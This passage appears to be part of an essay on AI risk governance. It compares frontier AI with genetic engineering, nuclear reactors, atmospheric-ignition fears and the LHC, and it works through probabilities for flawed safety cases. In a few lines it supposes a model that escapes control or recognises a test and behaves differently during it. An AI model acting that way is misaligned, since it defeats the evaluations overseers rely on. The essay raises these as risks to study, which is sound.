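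The method worked best in genetic engineering. In the mid-1970s biologists paused some experiments, then resumed them in sealed laboratories with bacteria too weak to live outside. To test one feared outcome, researchers put the genes of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. As results like this accumulated, officials loosened the rules.

Nuclear power shows how the method can fail. Early reactors were small enough for a strong building to contain an accident. By the late 1960s reactors had grown so large that a molten core might break through the building, and engineers had to rely on preventing a meltdown, even though the industry did not yet have much experience with reactors of that size.

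In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that if people must prove something safe before trying it, they lose whatever safety the trial would have produced. A new drug may harm some patients, but banning it harms the patients it would have cured and keeps doctors from learning how to use it safely. He thought societies usually do better by building the wealth and knowledge to recover from surprises than by trying to foresee them all.

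He was right that caution can lead to deaths, and regulators easily overlook people who die because something that could have saved them was never developed. But his preferred remedy, which bank regulators also use, works only if some people survive the failure, because the benefits of later trials can outweigh the harm from an earlier one only if those trials take place.

Morone and Woodhouse's approach keeps most of what Wildavsky wanted to protect, because it allows any trial whose worst result people can contain. For AI, this would mean encouraging experiments on weak models while demanding a much stronger case before anyone trains or runs a model that might escape control. It is hard to know where one kind of trial ends and the other begins. Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much the safe experiments would reveal about the dangerous ones.

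### How AI compares

| | Atmospheric ignition | The LHC | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before the event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theory good enough to limit the risk | Yes, using worst-case assumptions | In part | No |
| Record of survived natural trials | No close equivalent | Yes | No |
| Who checked | Project scientists | Mostly CERN scientists | Developers and invited outsiders |
| Decisions | One first test | One machine | Many models from several companies |
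| Can the hazard respond to the test? | No | No | Possibly |

AI development resembles both cases in uncomfortable ways. Developers have a warning but no disaster to study, and the people who understand the danger best mostly work for the organisations that want to go ahead. Developers also fear that a rival will succeed first, as the Manhattan Project's scientists feared Germany would.

Safety arguments for AI lack the features that made the physicists' answers convincing. Physicists could use the laws governing nitrogen nuclei to calculate an upper bound on the worst case without having measured everything. Nobody has an equivalent law for how a trained model will behave. A model might also recognise a test and act differently during it.

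Nature doesn't provide a reassuring record for AI either. Evolution has produced many intelligent animals without ending life on Earth, but none of them could copy itself in seconds or work on designing its successor. The closest precedent may be the arrival of humans, whose greater abilities gave them control over the fate of most other large animals. The analogy is loose and proves little about machines, but it can't support a claim that AI is safe in the way that the survival of old white dwarfs supports the safety of colliders.

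Another difference is that the physicists were debating whether a tiny probability was small enough to accept. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that taking remote catastrophes seriously would forbid almost anything, and replies that claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". These probabilities come from expert judgement, which is imprecise, but the article argues that decision-makers have nothing better to use. The median of 5% in the survey that Friedman cites is over 16,000 times the limit attributed to Compton. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey asked about AI's long-term effects and Compton was considering one explosion, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large.

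The flawed-argument formula matters little while risk estimates are as high as 5%, because a small chance of error hardly changes them, but it will matter once a developer claims that a model's risk is very low. Suppose the annual risk of a terminal failure is one in a million if the developer's safety case is sound and 1% if it is flawed, and there is a 1% chance that it is flawed. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, five times the one-in-50,000 target for five developers. A 1% chance of a flaw also looks optimistic after the mistake in OpenAI's safety case of September 2026.

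CERN could also have waited. No rival was about to switch on a similar machine, and another year of checking would have cost money and frustrated some physicists. If an AI developer stops to check its safety argument, its competitors may carry on with weaker arguments or none.
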